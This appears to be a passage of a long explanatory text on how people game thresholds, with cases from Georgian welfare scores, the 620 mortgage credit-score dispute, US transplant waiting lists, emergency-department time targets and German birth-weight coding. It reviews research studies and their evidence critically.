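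### When households ask for a second interview

In the country of Georgia, households themselves manipulated the scores. Since 2015 the country's main cash benefit has depended on a score that combines income, assets and family circumstances, and payments fall in steps as the score rises. The largest step, at 65,000, is about three times the size of the one at 57,000, where a household loses 10 lari per person per month. Households that think their score is wrong can ask for a new interview after a year, but those caught cheating lose their payments for at least a year.

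McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, compared households' first and final scores. The first scores were distributed smoothly at every threshold. The final scores bunched just below 65,000, but not at 57,000 or 60,000, where less money was at stake. About 10 percent of households just below 65,000 asked for a new interview, compared with about 30 percent just above it. The rate of interviews that the agency started itself, for example after a birth, did not jump at 65,000.

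McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat a request for a new interview as an attempt at manipulation, which seems too harsh. A household wrongly scored at 66,000 has good reason to ask for a new interview, while one wrongly scored at 64,000 has good reason not to. Requests and successful corrections would therefore both jump at the cutoff even if every household were honest.

At the second interview, households that had asked for it became much less likely to report livestock and other rural assets, relative to households that the agency had called back. Their reports of land and buildings, which are harder to hide, did not change. Some households may have left a cow with a neighbour for the day. Others may have sold one, but a sale at a fair price would also leave them about as well off as before.

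The households that responded to the line were poorer and more rural than others near it. They were 24 percent more likely to own livestock and 20 percent less likely to be in the top third by earned income. Households near the line were generally poor, living on an average of about 288 lari ($100) a month. When the attempt failed, women in the household were more likely to take formal jobs, which suggests that the family needed the money.

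The estimated cost to the state was 25 percent of what it had initially spent on the households in the study. McConnell and Millán-Quijano call this a conservative lower bound, but it presumably includes the cost of some households that had a fair complaint.

Officials who alter scores in bulk, as in Colombia, tend to reuse the same answers and are busiest before elections. Households, as in Georgia, act one at a time, so an auditor who searched for identical forms would find nothing. The Georgian case looks more like that of the European bank. In both, the first scores were smoothly distributed, and people came back mainly when they had missed the cutoff. Researchers could see the manipulation in each case because the first scores were still on record.

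### The dispute over 620

A threshold can also change how carefully people check a case. Keys and colleagues argued that loans just above the American credit score of 620 defaulted more than those just below it because lenders checked them less carefully. They attributed this to securitization, since investors preferred loans above the threshold.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, traced the 620 credit score cutoff to guidance from Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy mortgages from lenders. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac told lenders to do a basic review of borrowers above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a "particularly detailed review" below 620. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance in 1997. Both companies still bought loans below 620, but their contracts required lenders who sold to them to follow the guidance. The companies also built the cutoffs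 into their underwriting software, which many lenders used even for loans they meant to keep or sell elsewhere. A borrower at 619 was therefore more likely than one at 620 to get a manual check.

Bubb and Kaufman show with a simple model why a sensible lender might work this way, even if it never sold a loan. Suppose, for example, that a default costs the lender $50,000, and a manual check costs $500 and exposes half of the applicants who would default. On average, the check saves $25,000 (half of $50,000) times the applicant's chance of default. That covers the $500 only if the chance is at least 2 percent, so the lender checks all applicants whose scores imply at least that much risk and no others.

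Suppose 1,000 applicants score just on the risky side of that line, and about 20 of them would default. The check screens out ten of those 20, and the other ten default, which is about 1 percent of the 990 who get loans. Nobody checks the applicants just on the safe side, and about 2 percent of them default, twice the rate on the risky side, even though their scores indicate slightly lower risk.

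Both accounts therefore predict a jump in defaults at 620, but they differ over whether the *share* of loans that lenders sold must also jump there. The main data that Keys and colleagues used covered only sold loans, so the doubling they found at 620 could mean that lenders sold a larger share of their loans or that they made more loans.

Bubb and Kaufman had records of both sold and unsold loans. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate rose by 3.3 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from 23.2 percent, while the share that lenders sold fell by 0.6 points. Among larger loans, the number of borrowers rose from 1,530 at 619 to 3,238 at 620, and the default rate rose by 3.4 points. The share of these loans sold rose by only 2 points, from about 81 percent.

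The number of loans that lenders had kept also rose at a score of 620, and the default rate on those loans rose by 6.5 percentage points. Bubb and Kaufman point out that applying Keys and colleagues' method to these loans alone would lead to the conclusion that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

The 620 cutoff also persisted after the collapse of the private mortgage securities market, which was supposed to explain it. Private firms issued $1,146 billion of these securities in 2006 and only $58 billion in 2008, but lenders still made many more loans just above 620 than just below it in 2008 and 2009. They also made many more government-insured loans just above 620 in those years, although they sold virtually all such loans on both sides of the cutoff. An unusual number of these borrowers had scores of exactly 620 or 660. Bubb and Kaufman suggest that some had waited to apply until they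 reached the cutoff.

Keys and colleagues had anticipated the objection that lenders might use 620 for their own reasons. They looked at the US states of New Jersey and Georgia, which passed laws against predatory lending that also exposed buyers of loans to lawsuits. The jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank while the strict versions of the laws were in force, and soon returned after the states weakened them. Keys and colleagues concluded that the jump depended on how easily lenders could sell loans. But the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and Bubb and Kaufman found that the share of loans sold did not fall in either state. If Keys and colleagues were right, the default rate in these states should also have jumped at 620 when the strict laws were not in force. It did not, and it dropped at 620 while the laws applied.

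Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets. They argued that only private investors used the 620 cutoff, and only for loans with little paperwork, so adding the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought had hidden the effect. In *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (2011), Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets were not separate, since 18 percent of the loans in their main sample had passed between the two kinds of buyer. They also objected to studying loans with little paperwork on their own, because deciding how much paperwork to ask for is part of checking a borrower.

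Their most damaging point uses figures from the reply itself. At one lender that Keys and colleagues examined, the share of loans sold was over 90 percent and rose by 1.7 percentage points at a score of 620, while the default rate rose by 10 points from about 12 percent. A lender that already expects to sell nine loans in ten is unlikely to become so much more careless because its chance of selling rises by less than two points.

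Bubb and Kaufman give the more convincing account of where the 620 line came from. Their account doesn't rule out that securitization led to bad lending, as Keys and colleagues still maintained in their 2010 paper. Lenders who expected to sell nearly all their loans may have become careless on both sides of the line, and a comparison between 619 and 620 would miss that. In both accounts, lenders checked borrowers less carefully above 620. An investor who ranked approved loans by credit score alone would therefore have rated the riskier loans near the line as safer.

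## Changing treatment to gain priority: transplant waiting lists

The American heart transplant list ranks patients partly by the treatment they are receiving. Doctors choose that treatment, so they can move a patient up the list without making a false entry. A loan officer who deletes a debt from a form, by contrast, falsifies the record, because the customer still owes the money.

*The Blurred Line Between Gaming and Patient Advocacy* (Khazanie and Drazner, 2019) describes a patient with low blood pressure whose heart pumps too little blood. Some doctors would insert a balloon pump, a catheter in the aorta that inflates and deflates to help the heart, which would put the patient in status 2, the second most urgent of six tiers. Others would start inotropes, intravenous drugs that help the heart muscle pump, and the patient, though just as ill, would enter status 3.

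### From three tiers to six

Until October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing donor organs in the US, sorted heart patients into three tiers, 1A (the most urgent), 1B and 2. When it proposed a reform, the OPTN explained that so many patients had reached status 1A that waiting time mostly decided which of them came first. Parker, Churpek and colleagues, in *Trends in the Number and Medical Urgency of Adult Heart Transplant Candidates*, found that after 2006 hospitals became more likely to put less urgent patients in 1A, by treating them with lower doses of inotropes or with durable LVADs (left ventricular assist devices, pumps implanted for long-term use). In 2006 patients in status 1A died at 6.2 times the rate of patients in status 2, but by 2015 the ratio had fallen to 2.6.

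The 2018 policy created six tiers meant to rank patients by their risk of dying while waiting. The table simplifies the criteria. The transplant counts come from the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* by Colvin, Smith and colleagues.

| Status | Typical patient | Adult transplants in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On ECMO, a machine that pumps and oxygenates blood outside the body | 694 |
| 2 | On a balloon pump or another short-term pump | 2,277 |
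| 3 | On high-dose or multiple inotropes, with close monitoring | 418 |
| 4 | Stable on a durable LVAD, or with certain rarer heart diseases | 490 |
| 5 | Needs another organ as well | 40 |
| 6 | Everyone else on the active list | 208 |

A patient's tier greatly affects the wait. *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023) cites a study of 3,638 status 2 patients whose median wait for a heart was six days. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* reports a median wait of 429 days for patients who stayed stable on a durable LVAD, mostly in status 4.

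Carmack reports that when the OPTN asked for public comments in 2016, some commenters warned that hospitals would use balloon pumps to get patients into status 2, since a balloon pump is easier to insert than other devices. The OPTN's committee tightened the criteria but kept balloon pumps in status 2, because patients who had them were dying on the list about as often as other patients it planned to put in that status. But those deaths occurred when a balloon pump gave a patient no more priority than high-dose inotropes. Once it gave more, doctors had a reason to use it on patients who were less ill, so the old death rate was a poor guide to the new patients' risk.

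### Who joined the list and who got a heart

*Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy* (Parker, Chung and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,606 adults who joined the list between December 2017 and April 2018 with 1,567 who joined in the same months a year later. The share listed with a balloon pump rose by 4 percentage points and the share on ECMO by 1.2 points, while the share on low-dose inotropes fell by 18 points. Exception requests, in which a hospital asks for a status whose criteria the patient does not meet, rose by 12 points.

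Parker and colleagues also sorted the earlier patients into the new tiers, using their actual treatments, diagnoses and measurements, to show how full each tier would have been if doctors had carried on as before. The share of patients in status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than expected, while the shares in statuses 3, 4 and 6 were lower. A bunching study has to estimate what the distribution would look like without the threshold, but this method uses a real earlier population instead. It assumes that patients were about as ill one winter as the next.

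The gap was larger over a longer period. In *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, Ran, Chung and colleagues (2021) compared the 15 months before the change with the 15 months after it, with about 4,500 patients in each period. They expected 7.0 percent of the later patients (about 315) to be in the top two tiers, but hospitals listed 25.5 percent (roughly 1,150) there. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, 91 of the 96 hospitals listed significantly more patients in these tiers than expected, and the excess ranged from 4.8 to 50.4 percent.

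Another widely quoted figure covers only the patients who received hearts. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the share of these patients with a balloon pump rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent. (The 7.0 in both comparisons is a coincidence.) This share would have risen even if no doctor had changed a treatment. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients on a list have balloon pumps and that 500 hearts are available. If pumps don't affect priority, about 25 of the hearts go to patients with pumps, which is 5 percent. If those patients go first, all 50 get hearts, and the share doubles to 10 percent.

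Listings are therefore better evidence of what doctors did. Golbus, Ahn and colleagues analysed patient records in *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes*. About 5 percent of these patients had a balloon pump when they first joined the list in the three years before the change, and 14 percent did in the three years after.

However, data from the time of listing leave out patients who get a balloon pump later. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* looked at patients with congenital heart disease or with restrictive or hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, which are diseases of the heart muscle. Most joined the list in status 4 but tended to be in status 2 by the time of transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps. Such treatments generally do little for these patients, so they were more likely used to gain priority.

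### Asking for an exception

The OPTN had hoped that more precise tiers would make exceptions rarer. It also moved the review of requests to boards from other regions, so that reviewers would not judge patients competing with their own for the same hearts. Golbus and colleagues found that exceptions instead grew from 3.4 to 17.8 percent of first listings, and from 10.0 to 32.3 percent of transplants.

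Review boards approved 95.7 percent of these requests after the change. A refusal could come too late to matter, because hospitals could list a patient at the requested status before a board had decided. Of 184 requests that boards declined, 23 percent were for patients who received a heart while still at that status. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* found that the share of a hospital's patients with a request ranged from none to all, with a median of about 25 percent.

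Golbus and colleagues doubt that hospitals were using exceptions for healthier patients, because exception patients had weaker hearts after 2018 than before. But the earlier group included many people with rarer heart diseases, who qualified for status 4 under the new policy and so had less need of an exception. Comparing patients within the same tier is more useful. In status 2, patients with an exception died or became too ill for a transplant about as often as patients who met the criteria (hazard ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.22). This is only mildly reassuring, since nearly half of the patients in status 2 were there because of a balloon pump, and the question is whether those patients belonged in that tier.

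### When intensive care stopped counting

If doctors use a treatment mainly to gain priority, they should use it less once it no longer brings any. A change to the American liver waiting list on 1 March 2002 made it possible to test this. Before then, patients in an intensive care unit (ICU) had priority over all other patients. Afterwards, being in an ICU no longer affected priority, and the list ranked patients by their MELD score, which combines three blood tests and rises with the risk of death.

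In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, Snyder compared 5,221 transplants from the year before the change with 5,368 from the year after. The average MELD score at transplant rose from 18.3 to 20.0, so recipients were sicker, yet the share who came from intensive care fell from 24.4 to 13.4 percent.

That fall alone doesn't prove much, for the same reason as with balloon pumps. Once being in the ICU no longer gave patients priority, they would have made up a smaller share of recipients even if hospitals had admitted the same people. Snyder's better evidence is a comparison of areas where a single transplant centre received the local livers with areas where several centres competed for them.

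| Area | Recipients from intensive care, before | After | Average MELD score of those recipients, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One centre | 13.8% | 10.4% | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% | 26.0 | 31.3 |

A centre with no local rival had less to gain from putting a patient in intensive care, since most livers stayed in the area and would go to one of its own patients anyway. A centre with rivals could get a liver that would otherwise have gone to another hospital. Before 2002, centres with rivals had nearly twice the share of recipients in intensive care as centres without, and their intensive care recipients were healthier. After the change, both differences almost disappeared. The extra intensive care patients had therefore been mostly the healthier ones, as we would expect if hospitals had been admitting people to raise their priority.

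The drop in ICU use was still larger in areas with more centres after Snyder controlled for local trends, the shortage of livers and the number of transplants. The result for MELD scores was weaker, and was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. Snyder warns that the number of centres in an area isn't random, so the study doesn't prove that competition caused the behaviour. But an earlier study of heart transplants, which Snyder describes, found a similar pattern. Areas with more centres had more patients in the top tier, but only until the criteria became less subjective in 1999.

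Some hospitals may also have reported intensive care that patients were not receiving. Snyder quotes newspaper reports that some University of Illinois patients who were supposedly in intensive care spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. The university eventually paid $2 million. An inspector can detect this kind of false record by visiting the ward and seeing that the bed is empty.

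Snyder found no clear sign that this sent livers to the wrong people. If healthier patients had been displacing sicker ones, the average MELD score of recipients should have risen most in competitive areas after the change. It did not, and the estimates rule out an extra rise of more than about 0.7 points for each additional centre. Snyder attributes this to every competing centre moving its own sickest patients into intensive care, which left the order of the list almost unchanged. Hospitals still used intensive care beds for patients who did not need them, and an average could hide losses among the patients of a hospital that refused to do the same.

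### Gaming or advocacy

The physicians Khazanie and Drazner dislike the word "gaming" because it suggests something underhand. (Drazner had served on the committee that developed the 2018 heart policy.) They argue that a doctor's first duty is to the patient, and that an early transplant may save that patient's life. Doctors who interpret the rules strictly put their own patients at a disadvantage when other doctors do not. But they don't think "advocacy" is the right word either, because a hospital that does more transplants can earn more money and a better reputation, while one that does few can lose insurance contracts after a handful of unexpected deaths.

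A doctor who raises the status of a patient whose condition is no more urgent than before has gamed the list, whatever the motive, but may also have done the best thing for that patient. A balloon pump can cause bleeding or reduce the blood supply to other organs, but a patient may sensibly accept those risks to get a heart within a week. The harm falls on someone at another hospital, who has to wait longer.

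Defenders of the 2018 policy can point to fewer deaths. Quader, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing*, report that the death rate among the most urgent patients on the list fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years. (A patient-year is one person waiting for one year.) *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that urgent patients who were not on ECMO also became less likely to die or deteriorate while waiting, and that about as many as before were alive three years after the transplant. Wolfson, DePasquale and colleagues (2022), in *UNOS policy change benefits high-priority patients without harming those at low priority*, suggest that less urgent patients were not harmed.

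But the death rate within a tier can fall without anyone becoming safer. If a tier holds ten patients who each have a 30 percent chance of dying, and hospitals add ten with a 10 percent chance, the average falls to 20 percent. The rate in status 1 has also been erratic. It reached 149 per 100 patient-years in 2022 and fell to 100 in 2024, according to Colvin and colleagues. The death rate for the whole adult list isn't distorted by patients moving between tiers. It fell from 14.9 in 2013 to 8.7 in 2019 and was 8.4 in 2024, so most of the improvement came before the new tiers could have had much effect.

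The death rate among patients with balloon pumps is similarly hard to interpret. By 2022 they were dying on the waiting list at about the same rate as patients in status 3. The OPTN's committee took this as a sign that many did not belong in status 2, but some doctors replied that it showed how well the pumps worked. Either could explain the low death rate, so to choose between them researchers need to know how ill the patients were before the pump went in and whether doctors had tried drugs first.

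If balloon pumps and similar devices were simply becoming better treatment, their use should also have risen in hospitals where doctors had no priority to gain. Physician's Weekly summarises a study by Varshney and colleagues of cardiac intensive care patients with severe heart failure and cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot supply the body with enough blood. After the policy change, the odds that a patient at a US transplant centre would receive a temporary device roughly doubled, after adjustment for other differences. In other units, the share of patients receiving one stayed at about 24 percent. The comparison group was small, with 53 admissions before the change and 83 after, but the result suggests that the policy drove the increase.

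This evidence doesn't show whether the doctors were acting for their patients or their hospitals, since either motive could lead them to use a pump. Telling the motives apart would require cases where the interests of patients and hospitals differ. If a hospital used more pumps whenever its transplant numbers were low, for patients who were no sicker than usual, it would more likely be acting in its own interest. If it used them only for patients who were likely to die during a longer wait, that would look more like advocacy for those patients.

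### Trying drugs first

The OPTN eventually required hospitals to show that drugs had failed. Under a rule its board approved in December 2023, a patient with a balloon pump qualifies for status 2 only if inotropes failed to stabilise the patient's cardiogenic shock in the week before the pump went in. Emergencies are exempt, as are patients who develop a dangerous heart rhythm on the drugs. To keep a patient at status 2 after 14 days, the hospital must show that it tried to take the patient off the pump and failed. The rule took effect on 17 September 2025, after a long federal review of the new data forms (OPTN, 2025).

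Carmack estimates that between 65 and 83 percent of the 2,206 listings that qualified through a balloon pump in the policy's first three years would have failed this test. The estimate is probably too high, because the old status 2 form had no question about inotropes, and some hospitals may have tried them without reporting it. The new forms have one, so they will provide some of the missing information about patients' treatment before the pump.

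The rule also covers the Impella, a small pump that doctors thread into the heart through a blood vessel. The committee feared that hospitals would otherwise switch from balloon pumps to the Impella, and by 2024 many already had. That year 1,103 adults had an Impella at the time of transplant and 791 had a balloon pump, down from a peak of 952 in 2021. Part of the recorded rise in Impella use comes from a change in counting, because the OPTN counted one common model under other headings until 2023. The committee left out devices that require major surgery because it thought few doctors would put a patient through it to gain priority.

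By 2024, status 2 had become crowded, accounting for 54.9 percent of adult heart transplants. Colvin and colleagues see the problems of the old status 1A returning. Patients in status 2 received hearts at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2019, so being in status 2 helped them somewhat less than before.

The new rule still leaves hospitals some discretion. The committee chose to let doctors judge how long to try the drugs, so a brief trial might be enough. Hospitals can also still request an exception, and several people warned the committee that more hospitals would do so. The OPTN has postponed a plan to replace the tiers with a continuous score.

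The 2018 policy also discouraged the use of durable LVADs, which usually put a stable patient in status 4. Transplants in patients supported by an LVAD alone fell from 1,288 in 2016 to 600 in 2024. The OPTN has since approved a rule that raises stable LVAD patients to status 3 after six years on the device and to status 2 after eight, according to *Potential Impact of the OPTN Status Escalation Policy* (Ahn, Attia and colleagues, 2026). The OPTN scheduled the first phase for September 2026. Time on an implanted device is hard to fake, but few patients will wait long enough to benefit. If the first phase had applied on 1 June 2025, it would have moved up two of the 3,214 people on the list, according to a calculation in *Complications and Status Upgrades*.

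## Recording patients on the right side of a line: emergency care and birth weight

A transplant centre usually has to change a patient's treatment to get them more priority, but an emergency department can sometimes meet a waiting-time target just by changing what its computer shows.

Nurses sort arriving patients by urgency, a process called triage. Public hospitals in the Australian state of New South Wales use five categories. Each category has a time limit, and staff must see a set share of its patients within that limit. MedicalSearch's *Independent audit conducted into hospital triage times* lists the limits and shares.

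| Triage category | Time limit | Share staff must see in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1: immediately life-threatening | 2 minutes | 100% |
| 2: imminently life-threatening | 10 minutes | 80% |
| 3: potentially life-threatening | 30 minutes | 75% |
| 4: potentially serious | 1 hour | 70% |
| 5: less urgent | 2 hours | 70% |

A patient who waits 45 minutes counts as late in category 3 but on time in category 4. A nurse who is unsure between the two can therefore improve the hospital's figures by choosing category 4. But the category also affects the patient's place in the queue, so that choice can delay someone who needs help soon.

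Other targets cover the whole stay. England has a four-hour limit, which Australia also adopted, and in 2009 New Zealand told its hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95 percent of emergency patients within six hours. Staff can appear to meet such a target by recording that a patient has left when the patient is still there. They can also start timing late, as some English hospitals did by keeping arriving patients waiting in ambulances, a practice known as ramping.

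A third way is to move patients to a short-stay unit, a ward for people who need a few more hours of treatment or observation. The move stops the clock. Many patients in these units belong there, but others are only waiting for a bed elsewhere.

Hospitals can improve their figures without making false entries if the definitions are loose enough. In *Gaming National Emergency Access Target performance using Emergency Treatment Performance definitions*, Hession, Forero and colleagues (2019) recalculated the Australian four-hour figures for 32,184 visits in 2016. Stopping the clock when a patient was "ready for departure", instead of when the patient physically left, improved measured performance by 6 percent. A local interpretation of "transferred" improved the figure for admitted patients by 16 percent. In a computer simulation, adding short-stay beds also raised the score without shortening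 anyone's stay.

Ambulance services have had the same trouble with response times and call categories. England once required them to reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, reported that inspectors found about a third of services had "corrected" the recorded times of late arrivals to under eight minutes. Services classed anywhere from under 10 percent to over 50 percent of their calls as life-threatening.

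### Four hospitals in New Zealand

*Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) looked for three patterns in recorded stays from 2007 to 2012 at four hospitals, which together handled over a quarter of the country's emergency visits.

Hospitals recorded more stays of exactly 360 minutes than expected. About a tenth of stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes should be 360, but after the target came in, the share ranged from 11 to 38 percent (Lines 2020, *Games People Play*). The excess appeared only once hospitals had a target to meet, and earliest at Hospital 2, which had set its own six-hour limit in 2008. Some staff may have simply rounded to six hours, but rounding alone would not readily explain this timing.

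Another sign of gaming was a spike in departures in the last 15 minutes before the limit. Tenbensel and colleagues measured it by taking the percentage of admitted patients who left in those 15 minutes and subtracting the average for the 15-minute periods just before and after. If 9 percent left in the last 15 minutes, 4 percent in the period before and 2 percent in the period after, the spike is 6 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of gaming, because doctors who really do hurry as the limit approaches will produce a spike too.

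The remaining pattern, a cluster of stays under 15 minutes, appeared only at Hospital 4, where they made up 24 percent of all emergency visits in 2012. Family doctors had referred many of these patients, who went straight to the short-stay unit. Tenbensel and colleagues accept that this is legitimate care, but count it as gaming because emergency staff never looked after these patients. Including them made the target easier to meet, but the effect was fairly small. Hospital 4 reported that 97.8 percent of visits met the six-hour limit at the end of 2012, and removing 24 percent of visits, all of them on time, still leaves about 97 percent.

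| Hospital | Within six hours, April–June 2009 | Within six hours, October–December 2012 | Spending on the target per visit (NZ$) | Spike before six hours, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | 6.44 | Over 8 points |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | 15.14 | About 4 points |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | 17.42 | About 4 points |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | 32.32 | About 4 points |

The research team also had 68 interviews from 2011 and 2012. The interviewer had not asked about gaming, but staff at all four hospitals brought up clock-stopping themselves. A staff member at Hospital 2 said that nurses had patients "scanned out of the department before they reach the 6 hour mark", and thought this was unsafe. At Hospital 1, a staff member called the assessment unit a "dumping ground" for patients who were about to exceed the limit. A clinician at Hospital 3 objected to taking patients off the board early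 because staff needed to know who was in the department.

Hospitals 1 and 4 gamed the most by the end, for different reasons. At Hospital 1, managers pressed the emergency staff hard but had little money for extra beds, so staff used the space they had, including ward corridors. Hospital 4 spent five times as much per visit. Its gaming rose after it opened a new department with a short-stay unit in early 2011. This gaming came largely from decisions by senior managers. Hospital 3's managers pushed less, and some of its clinicians resisted. It was the one hospital that missed the target by a wide margin.

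Gaming at these hospitals grew as they got closer to 95 percent, whereas earlier research had suggested that the worst performers would game most. This fits the simple model of a cutoff, in which only those close enough to the line respond. Four hospitals are too few to settle the question, and Hospital 4 acquired its short-stay beds at about the time its performance improved.

Most of the real improvement in patient flow came in the target's first 18 months, before gaming intensified. Tenbensel and colleagues think gaming was inevitable because nobody independently checked the times.

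### What auditors found in Australia

After allegations that staff were manipulating triage data, the New South Wales health department commissioned the accounting firm Deloitte to audit 498,000 electronic records from 2007 across 11 hospitals. According to MedicalSearch, Deloitte found no inappropriate manipulation in the records it could match to paper documents.

It did find a few cases of what it called assumed compliance. Some staff recorded category 3 patients as on time if they had missed the 30-minute limit by three minutes or less. Others automatically recorded category 1 patients as seen within two minutes, because they assumed nobody would leave a dying patient waiting. But category 3 was the only category in which the hospitals missed their benchmark, by 8.2 percent. They would presumably have met it if staff had been changing times freely.

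The audit is good evidence against widespread tampering with the computer records after the event. It is weaker evidence against miscategorisation at triage, since a nurse who picks category 4 to gain time will write the same category on paper. Deloitte also criticised the old software because it let users change records and kept no log of the changes.

Queensland's auditors were more worried about the data. The Queensland Audit Office's *Measuring emergency department patient wait time* summarises its 2014–15 audit, which found spikes in discharges and in admissions to short-stay units just before the four-hour mark. The office concluded that hospitals were using the units for overflow, which took beds from patients who needed them. Busy staff often entered times afterwards, which was a more innocent reason for part of the spike in discharges. The auditors found no sign that trying to meet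 the target had compromised patient safety.

### Fewer deaths under England's four-hour target

England's target put hospitals under heavy pressure. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed it in a given week paid about $300 for every late patient, while it received an average of $140 per patient treated. Managers could also lose their jobs. Of all waiting-time targets, this one seemed the most likely to produce only gaming.

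Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The four-hour target had applied to every public hospital since 2004, and there were no comparable records from before then, so they used a bunching estimator like the one for Pakistani taxpayers. They treated 180 to 400 minutes as the range that the target might have distorted. The fitted curve estimates when patients would have left if the target had been removed but staffing and computer systems had stayed the same.

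On this estimate, the target shortened stays within that stretch by an average of 21 minutes, or 8 percent. For patients who left before four hours but would otherwise have stayed longer, the average reduction was 59 minutes.

The effect on deaths is harder to estimate, because the target changes which patients leave before four hours. Suppose that 80 patients with a 2 percent risk of death would have left in the fourth hour anyway, and that the target adds 20 sicker patients, with a 4 percent risk, who would otherwise have stayed longer. If the target had no effect on survival, the expected death rate in the combined group would be 2.4 percent. If the actual rate is 2.1 percent, the estimated benefit is 0.3 percentage points. Gruber and colleagues applied this method to the real records and found that deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 percent. After a year the reduction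 was about 3 percent.

This result depends on the assumption that the patients staff hurried through were similar to those who still stayed past four hours. If staff had hurried healthier patients, the expected death rate would be too high and the estimated benefit too large. The two groups were about the same age and equally likely to have come by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small. The groups' predicted risk of death did not differ, but the prediction explained only about 6 percent of the variation in deaths, so it could have missed substantial differences between the groups.

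Gruber and colleagues checked the last digits of recorded stays to see whether staff had produced the spike at four hours by entering false times, and concluded that staff had miscoded less than 1 percent of stays. That check would miss someone who entered 236 minutes instead of 240. Recorded stays also end at the admission decision, so the data don't show when admitted patients left the department. But falsifying times at random would not make patients less likely to die, and the mortality estimate already allows for sicker patients moving to the other side of the line.

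Faster care is the most likely reason for the fall in deaths. Stays shortened most for the most dangerous conditions, which also had the largest fall in deaths. The target also led doctors to admit more patients, raising the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or 12 percent. This increase was smaller when the wards were crowded, but deaths fell by about the same amount, so the extra admissions don't seem to have saved lives.

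The extra admissions did not detectably increase ward treatment or nights spent in hospital. Gruber and colleagues regard most of them as placeholders that stopped the waiting-time clock. They raised the cost to the government by about 5 percent. By the definitions used here, the placeholder admissions were gaming and the quicker care was real improvement. The same doctors did both under the same target. Even with the cost of the placeholders included, and assuming that each death averted added only one year of life, the target cost about $43,000 per year of life saved.

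### Vital signs near a trigger

Nurses on hospital wards also work with thresholds. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) to spot patients who are getting worse. It adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and the nurse should call a specialist team if the total is high. Under the scoring rules in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, 20 breaths a minute scores no points and 21 scores two, so a busy nurse might prefer to write 20.

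*Comparison of manual and automated respiratory rate measurements on hospital wards* found that 22.7 percent of the rates nurses recorded were exactly 20 and only 3.4 percent were 21, while readings from a wearable monitor had a smooth distribution. The nurses may have favoured values just below a trigger, or the pattern may come from how they counted. A nurse who counts breaths for 15 seconds and multiplies by four can record 20 or 24 but never 21, and the nurses' figures also had a peak at 24. That peak doesn't settle which explanation is right, because 24, like 20, is the last value before the NEWS2 score rises.

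Records of other vital signs suggest that habit and haste matter more than the triggers. Jackson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences*, analysed 4.4 million sets of readings from Oxford hospitals. They estimated that staff had wrongly entered 11.3 percent of temperatures as 36.0 °C, probably without taking them. This was more common when the previous readings had been normal, as one would expect if staff were taking a shortcut. Staff also rounded about 2 percent of blood pressures to the nearest ten. Under NEWS2, rounding a systolic pressure (the higher of the two figures) from 112 to 110 adds a point, so a nurse trying to keep the score down would avoid it.

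Jackson and colleagues did not test whether readings cluster on the side that avoids a call for help. There is little direct evidence that nurses record readings to avoid a call, and rounding explains that evidence equally well. A study could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the peak at 20 moves when a hospital changes its trigger.

Nurses may have little need to alter a reading, because they can record it honestly and then do nothing. In *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, researchers observing wards heard staff explain their inaction by saying "that is usual for the patient", which may sometimes have been right. In a South African trial, *Early warning scoring systems versus standard observations charts for wards*, nurses recorded no response to 121 of 128 triggers that they should have reported.

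### Newborns just under 1,500 grams

The evidence on birth weight is much stronger. German hospitals used to receive a daily rate for newborn care. From 2003 they moved to a fixed payment per case, which depends partly on the baby's weight and jumps at eight thresholds. In 2010 the average payment for a surviving baby who did not need surgery was €13,848 in the band from 1,500 to 1,999 grams, and €27,205 in the band just below. Newborns lose around a tenth of their weight in the first few days, so an inspector who weighs the baby later can't tell whether a midwife understated the birth weight by 20 grams.

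*What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015) examined German birth records from 1996 to 2010. In 2008 hospitals recorded 742 babies at 1,480 to 1,499 grams and 65 at 1,500 to 1,519 grams. Rounding cannot explain this gap, because a midwife who rounds to 1,500 grams puts the baby in the band that pays the hospital less.

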